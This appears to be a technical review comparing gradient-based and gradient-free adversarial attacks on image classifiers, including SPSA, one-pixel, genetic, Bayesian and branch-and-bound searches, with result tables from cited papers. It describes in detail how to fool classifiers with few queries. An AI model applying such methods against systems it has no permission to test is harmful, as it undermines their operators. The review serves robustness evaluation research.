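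SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except random-feature classifiers based on the Laplacian kernel, a standard measure of similarity. The table compares one of these classifiers, which has 50,000 features, to a Laplacian support vector machine (SVM), which computes the similarities exactly. Both classify images from KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters.

| L∞ budget | Random features: PGD | Random features: SPSA | SVM: PGD | SVM: SPSA |
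|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% | 89.87% | 90.27% |
| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% | 82.89% | 88.32% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% | 60.43% | 83.66% |
| 40/255 | 71.15% | 8.07% | 11.37% | 69.24% |

The random-feature classifier looks far more robust than the SVM against PGD at large perturbation budgets, but it has almost no robustness left against SPSA at 20/255.

Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the Laplacian kernel's frequencies, which are drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few are very large. A wave's slope is proportional to its frequency, so the highest-frequency waves can dominate the gradient even if they add little to the loss, like the ripple in the example above. Classifiers based on the Gaussian kernel also contain some high-frequency waves, but Yadav and colleagues think PGD recovers from them over several steps. On a Gaussian-kernel classifier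 for pictures of clothing, PGD reduced accuracy to 42.91% at 8/255, and SPSA reduced it to 49.19%.

Their conclusion that the other models do not mask gradients is less convincing. SPSA used only 16 random vectors per step for most models, and 32 for kernel logistic regression. For images of 784 pixels, the formula above gives cosines of 0.14 and 0.20. On the SVM, accuracy was almost 58 points higher under SPSA than under PGD at the largest budget in the table. An attack this weak can detect severe masking, as it did for the random-feature classifiers. But if masking had raised another model's accuracy under PGD by five or ten points, the average accuracies would probably not have revealed it.

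### A null result that missed thousands of queries' worth of errors

Gradient-free attacks can do worse than PGD even with many queries. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) tested a large CIFAR-10 model that they had adversarially trained with extra unlabelled images. The model kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA with 8,192 vectors for 40 steps, or about 655,000 queries per image, and 61.1% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts. The two attacks reached similar losses on most images, and SPSA was rarely better. The researchers took this as evidence against gradient masking.

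But MultiTargeted, a gradient attack that runs PGD toward each wrong class in turn, reduced the same model's accuracy to 56.3%. Untargeted PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 4.8% of the images, and SPSA for at least 8.6%.

SPSA was unlikely to expose this failure because it maximized the same margin loss as PGD, so both attacks can use all their steps targeting the same unsuitable wrong class. Similar final losses may mean that both attacks came close to the maximum, or that both stopped at the same poor local maximum.

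For some images where only MultiTargeted succeeded, Uesato and colleagues found signs of masking, because PGD's final loss varied from one restart to another. But when they plotted the loss around four such images, it looked fairly smooth. Correct gradients that lead to a poor local maximum would produce the same pattern.

### Other ways for the test to fail

A gradient-free attack with too few queries can make even an undefended model seem fairly robust. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier, using 100 images and an L∞ budget of 2/255. Its accuracy without an attack was 75%. With 256 vectors per step and up to 300 steps, SPSA reduced accuracy to 29%, while ZOO, which estimates the slope one pixel value at a time, reduced it only to 72%. With 8,192 estimates per step, SPSA reduced it to 0% and ZOO to 10%. Carlini and colleagues say it is not abnormal for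 black-box attacks to need more than 100,000 queries.

**Randomness inside the model.** In 2019, Carlini and colleagues named randomized models as the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. SPSA divides a small difference in loss by a small distance, which magnifies noise. If the noise in each loss reading has a standard deviation of 0.01, then with a step size of h = 0.01 the noise in the estimated slope has a standard deviation of 0.7. Square Attack compares each new square with the best loss reading so far, so one lucky reading can make it reject later squares that would improve the attack.

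Their remedy is to hold the randomness fixed, check that the attack succeeds, and then restore the randomness gradually. If the attack fails even with the randomness fixed, the problem is probably in the attack.

SPSA and Square Attack rely on small changes in the model's scores. If a defense rounds the scores heavily, most queries return the same value and neither attack can make progress. An attack that uses only the predicted label still works when scores are rounded or hidden, but it needs many more queries.

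A gradient-free attack can fail when its search doesn't suit the budget. On the L∞-trained MNIST model under an L2 budget of 2.5, the gradient-free attack SignHunter left 94.9% accuracy, while PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% and Square Attack, also gradient-free, left 2.4%. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute SignHunter's result to its search, which tries only the corners of a small cube inside the L2 ball. Testing with SignHunter alone would have made this model look robust.

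### What to report for each image

A useful check gives four numbers instead of two averages. They can be worked out approximately for the adversarially trained model from 2018, counting images that the model got wrong without an attack as successes for both attacks:

| | SPSA succeeds | SPSA fails |
|---|---|---|
| PGD succeeds | 48.8% | 4.2% |
| PGD fails | 0.2% | 46.8% |

The 0.2% is the figure relevant to gradient masking, but the figure to publish is 46.8%, the robust accuracy against both attacks together. Carlini and colleagues likewise recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging.

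The report should also give each attack's final margin loss and number of queries for every image. The margins show near misses, which a success count omits. If only the gradient-free attack succeeded, the evaluator can rerun PGD with more restarts, each wrong class as a target, and gradients averaged over noise. If extra restarts or targets are enough, the original PGD run was probably too weak. If only averaging helps, gradient masking is more likely.

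When the gradient-free attack finds no adversarial examples that PGD missed, the result means little without a control. The evaluator should run the same attack, with the same number of queries, on an undefended model of the same size, where it should succeed on nearly every image. A second control is a copy of that model with deliberately broken gradients, such as one that rounds its input. PGD should fail on this copy, and the gradient-free attack should still succeed. Doubling the number of queries then shows whether the search stopped too early.

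## What do evolutionary and Bayesian searches contribute?

Evolutionary algorithms keep a set of candidate solutions, change them at random and retain the better ones. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the loss values seen so far and uses it to choose the next query. Both need only the classifier's outputs. Good evidence shows that such searches can attack a closed model with few queries, in some tests fewer than 20 per image. There is almost no evidence that they find errors white-box PGD misses, because their developers have mostly compared them with other black-box attacks.

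### One generation of the one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) lets the attacker change a single pixel by any amount. The attack searches with differential evolution, which builds new candidates from the differences between old ones.

Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 random candidates. To produce a child, it picks three candidates a, b and c at random and computes

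child = a + 0.5 (b − c).

Here is one such step for a CIFAR-10 image:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 12 | 200 | 30 | 40 |
| b | 20 | 8 | 250 | 90 | 10 |
| c | 14 | 10 | 130 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.5 (b − c) | 3 | −1 | 60 | 20 | −30 |
| Child | 13 | 11 | 260, clipped to 255 | 50 | 10 |

(Su and colleagues print a plus sign between b and c, but this must be a misprint. It would give the child a red value of 390.)

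The child then competes only with its parent. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to answer "dog" and the parent's pixel gives that class a probability of 0.12. The child replaces the parent if its pixel gives a higher probability, such as 0.19. Otherwise the parent stays. The attack does this for all 400 candidates, which takes 400 queries, and then starts the next generation. It stops when the target class passes 50% or after 100 generations, so one targeted attack takes at most 40,400 queries.

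The step size adjusts automatically. Early on, the candidates are spread over the whole image, so the differences between them are large. Once most candidates have gathered around one promising pixel, b − c is small and the children stay nearby. Because each child can replace only its own parent, groups of candidates around different pixels can survive side by side.

### How often one pixel is enough

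Su and colleagues attacked three undefended networks with 500 images each, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. At least one attempt succeeded on 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% of the images. The images came from Kaggle's altered version of CIFAR-10, in which some were already blurred or had a few bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10, in a more restricted test, the rates were 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. On ImageNet, changing one pixel was enough for 16.04% of the images.

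The follow-up study *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) counts a success only if the network classified the image correctly before the attack, which suggests that the original success rates may include images the network already misclassified. It also notes that a network can be vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to one-pixel attacks, or the reverse. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) changes five pixels instead of one but penalises large changes, which keeps the average change to 19.39 of 255 levels per colour channel.

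Avoiding gradients is reasonable when an attack can change only one pixel, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and this attack may move a pixel by 200 levels. However, the results don't show that evolutionary search is necessary. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can be set to eight extreme colours, with every channel at either 0 or 255. Trying every combination of pixel and extreme colour would take 8,192 queries, about a fifth of the maximum for one targeted run, and the same queries would cover all nine target classes. If most successful changes are extreme, this simple search would find nearly as many errors as evolutionary search.

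### Genetic algorithms combine whole perturbations

A genetic algorithm produces each child from two parents. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, use one for targeted attacks with an L∞ budget. Every candidate is a complete perturbed image, and the first generation is the original plus random noise. Each later generation goes through these steps:

1. **Fitness.** Compute the log of the target class's probability minus the log of the probability of all the other classes together.
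2. **Selection.** Copy the best candidate unchanged, then draw pairs of parents for the rest, favouring the fitter ones.
3. **Crossover.** Take each pixel value of the child from one parent or the other.
4. **Mutation.** Add random noise to a few pixel values and clip the result to the budget.

For example, if three candidates have fitness values of −2, −3 and −6, the selection rule at a temperature of 1 picks them with probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. A higher temperature makes these probabilities more equal.

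Crossover works well with an L∞ budget because if two parents are within the budget, so is any child that takes each pixel value from one parent or the other. This is not true of an L2 budget. For example, crossing the perturbations (ε, 0) and (0, ε) can give (ε, ε), which exceeds an L2 limit of ε by 41%.

As printed, the crossover rule favours the worse parent during the search. It takes a value from the first parent with probability F₁/(F₁ + F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are the parents' fitness values. Fitness is negative whenever the target class has a probability below 50%, and above 50% the attack has already succeeded. With F₁ = −2 and F₂ = −6, for example, the better parent supplies only 25% of the values. Using the probabilities from the selection step instead would avoid this.

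Alzantot and colleagues report that GenAttack needed 2,126 times fewer queries than ZOO on MNIST, 2,568 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 237 times fewer on ImageNet. ZOO is a weak baseline for query counts because it estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, so a full gradient for a 299-by-299 colour image would take 536,406 queries. On ImageNet, GenAttack had to search a lower-dimensional space and adjust its mutation settings during the run.

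GenAttack also fooled ImageNet classifiers defended by non-differentiable or random changes to the input, which makes it useful to an attacker who sees only outputs. But Alzantot and colleagues acknowledge that a white-box attacker can break the non-differentiable defenses by approximating the gradient. GenAttack's success against them therefore doesn't show that it finds adversarial examples a well-run gradient attack would miss.

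*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evolutionary methods, describes several attacks derived from these. POBA-GA (2019) uses selection, crossover and mutation to balance attack success against the size of the perturbation. SparseEvo uses only the predicted label from the model and evolves a mask that determines which pixels to change.

### Natural evolution strategies

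Natural evolution strategies (NES) belong to the evolutionary family, but attackers use them to estimate a gradient. Instead of the loss at one point, NES maximizes the average loss over a cloud of random points around it:

J(x) = E[ L(x + σu) ],

where u is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the size of the cloud. The gradient of this average is

∇J(x) = E[ L(x + σu) · u ] / σ.

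*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) derives this formula by writing the average loss as an integral and differentiating the probability density instead of the loss. The formula contains no derivative of L, so an attacker can estimate it by querying the model at random points and averaging the results.

J is a smoothed copy of L, so NES, like SPSA, can work despite fine ripples in the loss. For the rippled loss in the previous section, averaging with σ = 0.003 keeps the slope of J between 0.98 and 1.02.

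*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) uses this estimate in an ordinary first-order attack. The method keeps no population between steps, so it is closer to PGD and SPSA than to GenAttack. It can get past small ripples in the loss, but on a smooth loss with a poor local maximum, it is likely to stop where PGD does.

NATTACK is closer to evolutionary search. *AdvFlow* (2020) describes it as searching for a distribution of allowed images that fool the model, so it can produce many adversarial examples instead of one.

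### Learning which pixels to change together

NES attacks usually sample all pixels independently and with the same variance. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also learns how much to vary each pixel and which pixels to vary together. It draws candidates from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix σ²C, moves m toward the better candidates, and adjusts C to make steps like the successful ones more likely. If good candidates tend to brighten two pixels at once, C gains a positive entry for that pair, and later candidates will often change both in the same direction.

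The matrix C has too many entries to determine with a few thousand queries. It has 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image and almost 23 billion for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Dong and colleagues list two ways around this. A 2019 attack compresses the perturbation before running CMA-ES. EvoIBA, a label-only attack from 2024, searches near the decision boundary with a version that learns only the diagonal of C. That version adapts how much each value varies, but does not learn which values should change together.

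### How Bayesian optimization picks a query

Unlike an evolutionary search, which discards most of what it observes, Bayesian optimization uses every observation to predict the loss at untested points. The predictions usually come from a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby points have similar losses and gives a predicted mean and an uncertainty for every possible point.

Let y be the list of observed losses, c the loss expected before any query, K the matrix of similarities between the queried points, and k the list of similarities between those points and a new point x. The predictions are

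mean: c + kᵀK⁻¹(y − c)

variance: s² (1 − kᵀK⁻¹k),

where s is the uncertainty before any query. An acquisition function then scores each candidate point. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which the loss at x would exceed the best loss so far, counting a worse result as zero.

Suppose the attacker controls a single number, and the margin loss was −1.0 at 0 and −0.2 at 1. With c = −0.6, s = 0.5 and the Matérn similarity function that most of these attacks use, three candidate points look like this:

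| Candidate | Predicted loss | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | −0.14 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3.0 | −0.51 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Of these, the attack would query 1.5, where the prediction is best. The point at 3.0 still scores fairly well because so little is known about it. The point at 0.5 lies between two poor results, so it is hardly worth a query.

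Bayesian optimization works badly with many variables, because a few hundred observations give almost no information about most of a space with 150,000 dimensions. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019) therefore searches over a coarse grid, typically with 18 by 18 cells for each colour channel, or 972 numbers in total. To query the model, the attack enlarges the grid to the size of the image, so each cell becomes a square about 12 pixels wide, and clips the values to the L∞ budget. On MNIST, smaller grids worked better than searching all 784 pixels, but a grid with only nine cells was too coarse.

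### What 200 queries can achieve

Shukla and colleagues attacked undefended ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 200 queries per image. The table gives success rates, with the mean number of queries for successful attacks in brackets. Parsimonious is a local search that treats the problem as discrete.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 15.20% (152) | 20.27% (152) | 16.41% (152) |
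| Bandit | 56.59% (44) | 66.44% (40) | 62.10% (45) |
| Parsimonious | 72.26% (79) | 70.75% (80) | 60.16% (84) |
| Bayesian optimization | 74.16% (17) | 81.60% (13) | 62.95% (22) |

The reported reduction of up to 80% is the difference in mean queries between Parsimonious and Bayesian optimization, which works out at 74% to 84%. The gain in success rate is clear only on Inception-v3. NES was unlikely to succeed in this test because it made queries in batches of 100, so it could take only two steps. With more than 1,000 queries, both Bandit and Parsimonious did better than Bayesian optimization.

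The Gaussian process may not account for much of the saving. The median successful attack took six queries on each of the three networks. The attack starts with five random perturbations, and the printed algorithm first checks for success on the sixth query, so at least half of the successes came on the first check. Random perturbations of this kind are already strong. Shukla and colleagues draw each cell from a standard normal distribution and clip it to ±0.05, which puts about 96% of the cells at the limit. This produces a pattern of coloured squares, and Square Attack's success shows that such patterns fool convolutional networks well. A fair test of the Gaussian process would compare it with random patterns on the same grid.

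### Bayesian optimization with labels only

This question matters even more in Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget*, work first released in 2020. Here the attacker sees only the predicted label and has 1,000 queries. These are the success rates under L∞ budgets of 0.05 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST:

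| Attack | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 5.73% | 2.87% | 12.55% | 2.91% |
| Sign-OPT | 10.31% | 7.51% | 31.87% | 7.02% |
| Bayesian optimization | 67.48% | 44.29% | 70.38% | 90.35% |

The lead is very large, but the baselines, OPT and Sign-OPT, were designed to find the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest, and they use many queries to measure distances. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT needed five times as many queries to reach the same success rate. Shukla and colleagues also expect existing attacks to come close to their method's success rates if given 50,000 to 100,000 queries. Their method is therefore faster, but there is no sign that it finds errors the slower attacks could never find.

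The Gaussian process can contribute little to this result. The attack scores an error as 0 and a correct answer as −1, and it stops at the first error. Every observation the process can use is −1, so none of them shows which direction is better. Shukla and colleagues point out that the process still steers the search away from points already tried, but random points in a space of several hundred dimensions are far apart anyway.

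Their L2 experiments show how much the choice of search space matters. The attack there uses only slow waves across the image, and in one test they gave Sign-OPT the same restriction. With an L2 budget of 20, the success rates were:

| Network | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT, slow waves only | Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.51% | 55.97% | 66.67% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.78% | 34.79% | 39.92% |
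| VGG16 | 60.63% | 70.81% | 71.99% |

The restriction alone closed between 54% and 90% of the gap. In another test on ResNet-50, replacing the waves with random vectors reduced the success rate of Bayesian optimization from 66.67% to 33.33%.

### Starting from another model's loss

An attacker often has a second model for the same task, and adversarial examples for one model frequently work on another. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses the second model's loss f′ as the starting guess for the target's loss f, so the Gaussian process only has to model the difference between the two.

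They prove that the shortfall from the best possible loss, summed over all queries, is at most proportional to ‖f − f′‖, a measure of how large and how rough that difference is. Ordinary Bayesian optimization has the same bound with ‖f‖ in its place. A starting guess therefore improves the guarantee only if ‖f − f′‖ is smaller than ‖f‖, which may not hold even when the two models are related. For example, if f and f′ have the same size and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.4, then ‖f − f′‖ is 1.10 times ‖f‖, and the guess makes the bound worse.

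To correct this, the attack uses λf′ and estimates the weight λ from the queries so far. In this example the best weight is 0.4, which reduces the difference to 0.92 times ‖f‖. In the experiments, the estimated weight after five rounds was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the success rate was 77.5% with ordinary Bayesian optimization, 43.9% with λ kept at 1, and 83.6% with the estimated weight.

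Cheng and colleagues ran many black-box attacks with the same limit of 1,000 queries, so the attacks can be compared. The P-RGF attack uses only the second model's gradient.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended ResNet-50 | ImageNet, undefended transformer | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 79.9% | 41.4% | 9.2% |
| NATTACK | 94.3% | 63.4% | 18.7% |
| Square Attack | 94.2% | 71.0% | 13.2% |
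| P-RGF | 98.4% | 52.7% | 23.4% |
| Bayesian optimization | 99.6% | 77.5% | 26.1% |
| Bayesian optimization with λf′ | 100.0% | 83.6% | 36.2% |

On the undefended ResNet-50, the starting guess reduced the mean number of queries from 83 to 15, but the attacker needs a suitable second model. For the adversarially trained target, Cheng and colleagues used another adversarially trained model because a normally trained one would have helped little.

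Much of the gain probably comes from the second model rather than from the search. The median attack on CIFAR-10 took 11 queries, ten of them random starting points, so the first point the method chose was usually enough. With λ near 1, that point lies close to where f′ is highest. An attacker could look for such a point by running PGD on the second model, then test it on the target with a single query, but the main comparison doesn't include this attack.

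The attack uses few queries but a good deal of computation. Before each query, it maximizes its acquisition function by gradient ascent, which requires repeated passes through the second model.

### Evolving the input to an image generator

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, generate new images instead of modifying existing ones. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image of a requested class. An evolutionary algorithm searches for latent vectors whose images the classifier gets wrong. The vectors have 100 numbers for MNIST and 80 for CIFAR-10, so the search covers far fewer dimensions than a search over pixels would.

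The attack can use any image that the generator can produce for the requested class, and it treats that class as the correct answer. There is no original image, so no ε-ball limits the change. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could recognise all the images correctly, but they describe no test with human viewers. Such a test matters because the evolutionary algorithm repeatedly adds noise to the latent vectors. This may move them away from those on which the generator was trained, and a requested 3 may then look like a 9.

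The best success rates were 35% on digits and 75% on objects. These are shares of all the images that the algorithm generated during its search, 1.5 million for the digits, so they are not comparable with the success rates of the other attacks, which count attacked images. Once a population has found one weakness, it can produce thousands of similar images that all count as successes. For the digit 3 there were 108,399 errors, 63,784 of which the classifier labeled as 9, while for the digit 9 there were only 1,698.

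Given the same number of evaluations, the evolutionary algorithm produced 28% more errors on digits and 36% more on objects than a local search with restarts. This is reasonable evidence for using a population and crossover in the latent space, but it does not show an advantage over gradient-based search. The generator and classifier are both neural networks, so a white-box attacker could compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent vector and use gradient ascent.

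### The missing comparison with white-box PGD

Bayesian optimization can be compared indirectly with PGD on Inception-v3. Within 200 queries, Bayesian optimization fooled the network on 81.60% of ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 0.05. In the Frank-Wolfe experiments of Chen and colleagues, white-box PGD attacked the same type of network with the same budget and succeeded on all 250 images, even though it had to produce a particular wrong class. On undefended networks like this one, PGD leaves almost no errors for another method to find.

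Adversarially trained models leave more room to improve on PGD. A guided search can find many errors on such a model, as the 36.2% success rate in the last column of Cheng and colleagues' results shows. But the table contains only black-box attacks, so it is unknown whether PGD would have failed on any of those images. PGD can be compared with this search despite the coarse grid, because every enlarged grid that satisfies the budget lies in the cube that PGD searches, and enlarging a grid is linear, so gradients pass through it easily. Running PGD on both the 972 grid values and the full image would separate the effect of the search space from that of the search method.

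Dong and colleagues conclude that even among black-box attacks, it is hard to isolate what evolution contributes, because studies often change the representation, fitness function, feedback and query budget at the same time. They call for more controlled comparisons with other black-box methods. They also describe memetic algorithms, which improve each member of a population by local search. In a white-box attack, that local search could be PGD. Comparing such a population with the same number of independent PGD restarts, image by image, would show whether selection and crossover find errors that gradients alone do not.

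## Can searching a network's linear regions find errors PGD misses?

A ReLU network is exactly linear on each region of the input space where the same hidden units are on. An attack can therefore search over on-off patterns instead of following the gradient of the loss. On small networks, such searches have found errors that AutoAttack and hundreds of PGD restarts missed. But in the most careful test, they found such errors on at most 0.32% of the test images, and the strongest searches do not scale to large networks.

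### One small problem per region

Within each region, the logits are Wx + b for a fixed W and b, as in the section on second-order attacks. A unit is on when its input is positive and off (outputting zero) when its input is negative, so each unit contributes one linear inequality. Together, these inequalities define the region.

Take a single pixel with a change u, a budget of 0.10, one hidden unit and the margin loss

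m(u) = −0.02 + 0.1u + ReLU(−u − 0.04).

At the original image the slope is 0.1, so PGD raises the pixel to its limit. There m is −0.01, and the classifier is still right. A search over patterns has two cases to check:

- With the unit off, m = −0.02 + 0.1u. This reaches zero only at u = 0.20, outside the budget.
- With the unit on, m = −0.06 − 0.9u. This reaches zero at u = −0.067, so the classifier errs from there down to −0.10.

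PGD would also find this error if it started below −0.04, which happens in 30% of random starts. In an image with thousands of pixels, the share of starting points that lead to an error can be far smaller.

Checking every region would find the smallest change to the input that causes an error. But a network with N hidden units can have up to 2ᴺ regions, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 units, so a practical attack has to choose which ones to check.

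### Choosing regions at random

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, choose linear regions at random but solve the problem within each one exactly. In each region, they look for the smallest L2 change that raises some wrong logit to the level of the correct one. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. Under L1 or L∞ it would be a linear program. The attack is "gradient-free" in that it doesn't follow the loss gradient, but it is still a white-box attack because it needs the network's weights.

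Croce and Hein draw random points around the best adversarial examples found so far and solve the regions that contain those points. They don't move from each region to the next because the best point in a region usually lies where many of its walls meet, which leaves far too many neighbours to check. Random sampling is also more likely to pick large regions. The attack keeps some examples that are up to 1.5 times as far from the original as the best one, so that the search doesn't settle in one area too early. With their settings, it tries at most 1,531 points per image.

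On two tiny MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units, where the true optimum was known, the region attack found the smallest possible change for all 50 test images. Carlini and Wagner's attack made changes 3% and 7% larger than necessary on average, and 45% larger in the worst case. On 16 of 18 bigger networks, which had 1,024 to 10,240 hidden units, the region attack's changes were on average 1.3% to 9.0% smaller than Carlini and Wagner's.

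Searching linear regions can still get stuck. On one of those networks, Croce and Hein took 79 images where their attack had found a clearly larger change than Carlini and Wagner's attack, and restarted their own six times from its last result. It then found a smaller change than Carlini and Wagner's on only 24 of the images.

### Larger networks and lower robust accuracy

The 2018 experiments measured only distances and did not compare the attack with PGD. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) made the attack about a thousand times faster and then compared it with PGD in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*.

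The largest network has 2.9 million units, so for a CIFAR-10 image the region's inequalities would fill a matrix with almost nine billion entries. The new solver never builds this matrix because it needs only the matrix's products with vectors, which it computes using forward and backward passes through the network. It also keeps a lower bound on the distance from the original image to any error in the region, and stops searching the region as soon as that bound exceeds the size of the smallest successful change found so far. To find starting points, the attack moves in a straight line from training images of other classes toward the original image until it reaches the decision boundary.

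These are robust accuracies on 500 test images under L2 budgets. PGD used 10,000 random restarts of 40 steps each, and Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) ran for up to 100,000 iterations.

| Model | L2 budget | PGD | C&W | Region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ training | 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| MNIST, L∞ training | 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| MNIST, L2 training | 2.5 | 36.6% | 46.4% | 41.6% |
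| Traffic signs, L∞ training | 1.25 | 13.0% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training | 0.5 | 48.4% | 48.4% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training | 1.25 | 32.4% | 12.0% | 13.0% |

On the L∞-trained MNIST model with a budget of 2.0, the region attack broke at least 94% of the images that PGD could not break in 10,000 attempts. It also did well on networks trained to be provably robust. At the same budget, one such MNIST model kept 27.0% accuracy under PGD but only 4.8% under the region attack.

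On CIFAR-10 with the larger budget, PGD missed errors on about a fifth of the images, but C&W found them with ordinary gradients. PGD maximized cross-entropy with a fixed step size of a quarter of the budget, and these choices may explain its failure there more than its reliance on gradients does. On the L2-trained MNIST model, PGD beat the region attack by five points.

The region attack is also slow. It took 150 hours to attack 500 images on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, or 18 minutes per image. PGD with all its restarts took about two minutes per image for each budget.

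### A gradient attack that found the same errors

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, the minimum-distance attack in AutoAttack, soon afterwards. FAB makes it doubtful that the large L2 gaps required a search over linear regions.

At each step, FAB uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the decision boundary as flat. It finds the points on this flat boundary nearest to the current image and to the original image, then moves to a weighted average of the two. Whenever the result is misclassified, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back toward the original and continues from there. In a ReLU network, the flat approximation is exact within the current region, so FAB solves nearly the same problem as the region attack but doesn't require the solution to stay inside the region. The estimated distance to the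 boundary is the margin divided by the length of its gradient, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it.

Croce and Hein compared these attacks under L2 on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models with five budgets each. Average robust accuracy was 45.1% under C&W, 44.9% under PGD with 100 restarts, 37.0% under the region attack and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. With only ten restarts, FAB still lowered it to 36.4%. They attribute PGD's poor results on the L∞-trained MNIST model to gradient masking. The gradient-free attacks and the averaged gradients in earlier sections also broke models of this kind under L2 budgets, which supports this explanation. The region attack exposed a real weakness in PGD, but FAB, a gradient attack that needs much less computation, exposes it too.

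### BaB-Attack and the cases that nothing else could settle

A stricter test starts from images on which strong gradient attacks have already failed. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents BaB-Attack, which was built for such images.

It starts from an exact description of the network. Let z be a unit's input, a its output and s its state, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. If z always lies between ℓ and h for the allowed images, with ℓ negative and h positive, the unit obeys

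a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ h·s, a ≤ z − ℓ(1 − s).

These inequalities force a to be zero when s = 0 and to equal z when s = 1. Everything else in the network is linear, so finding the highest margin loss is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can solve it, but slowly.

Branch and bound fixes the states of some units and computes an upper limit on the margin loss for any setting of the rest. If the limit is negative, the branch contains no adversarial example and the search can drop it. In the one-pixel example, the highest margin loss with the unit off is −0.01, so only the other branch remains. Verifiers, which are programs that prove robustness, already work this way. They usually split the branch with the highest limit first, which produces a wide, shallow tree. An attack has to search deep enough to find an actual image.

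BaB-Attack combines three searches that share information. It first runs PGD from diverse starting points and keeps a pool of images that the model barely classifies correctly, each producing a different on-off pattern in the network.

Next, a beam search works down the tree on a graphics processor. In each round it takes the current branches, tries all 256 settings of eight more units, and uses a verifier to compute the limit for every new branch. It discards the branches without an adversarial example and samples some of the rest, favouring high limits. A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising branches. The attack also fixes the units that have the same setting across the near misses, which leaves the solver a smaller problem.

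The third part is a local search around a near miss. Suppose that three near misses have the patterns 1101, 1001 and 1111. All three agree on the first and last units, so the attack keeps those as they are and frees the middle two, which leaves four patterns instead of 16. The solver looks for the best image among these, and if it still doesn't fool the model, it joins the pool. In the experiments, a single dissenting near miss was apparently enough to free a unit. (The printed rule, taken literally with the printed threshold, would free every unit.)

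### Eighty-eight errors in 3,200 hard cases

Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack and two PGD attacks on all 10,000 test images for each network. Both PGD attacks tried several target classes, with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, which is at least half a million gradients per image. They then ran a verifier on the images that no attack could break, and counted an image as a hard case if the verifier could not prove it robust. The perturbation limit was an L∞ distance of 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

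| Network | Proved robust | Broken by earlier attacks | Hard cases | Broken by BaB-Attack | Broken by Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 4 |
| B (MNIST) | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 | 3 |
| C (CIFAR-10) | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 0 |
| D (CIFAR-10) | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 0 |
| E (CIFAR-10) | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 | 0 |
| F (CIFAR-10) | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 | 0 |

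BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 hard cases. Square Attack, with more queries than it gets in AutoAttack, broke seven, and FAB with extra steps broke none. A general mixed-integer solver broke 56 within the same one-hour limit. Its successful attacks usually took longer, averaging up to 37 minutes, compared with under three minutes for BaB-Attack.

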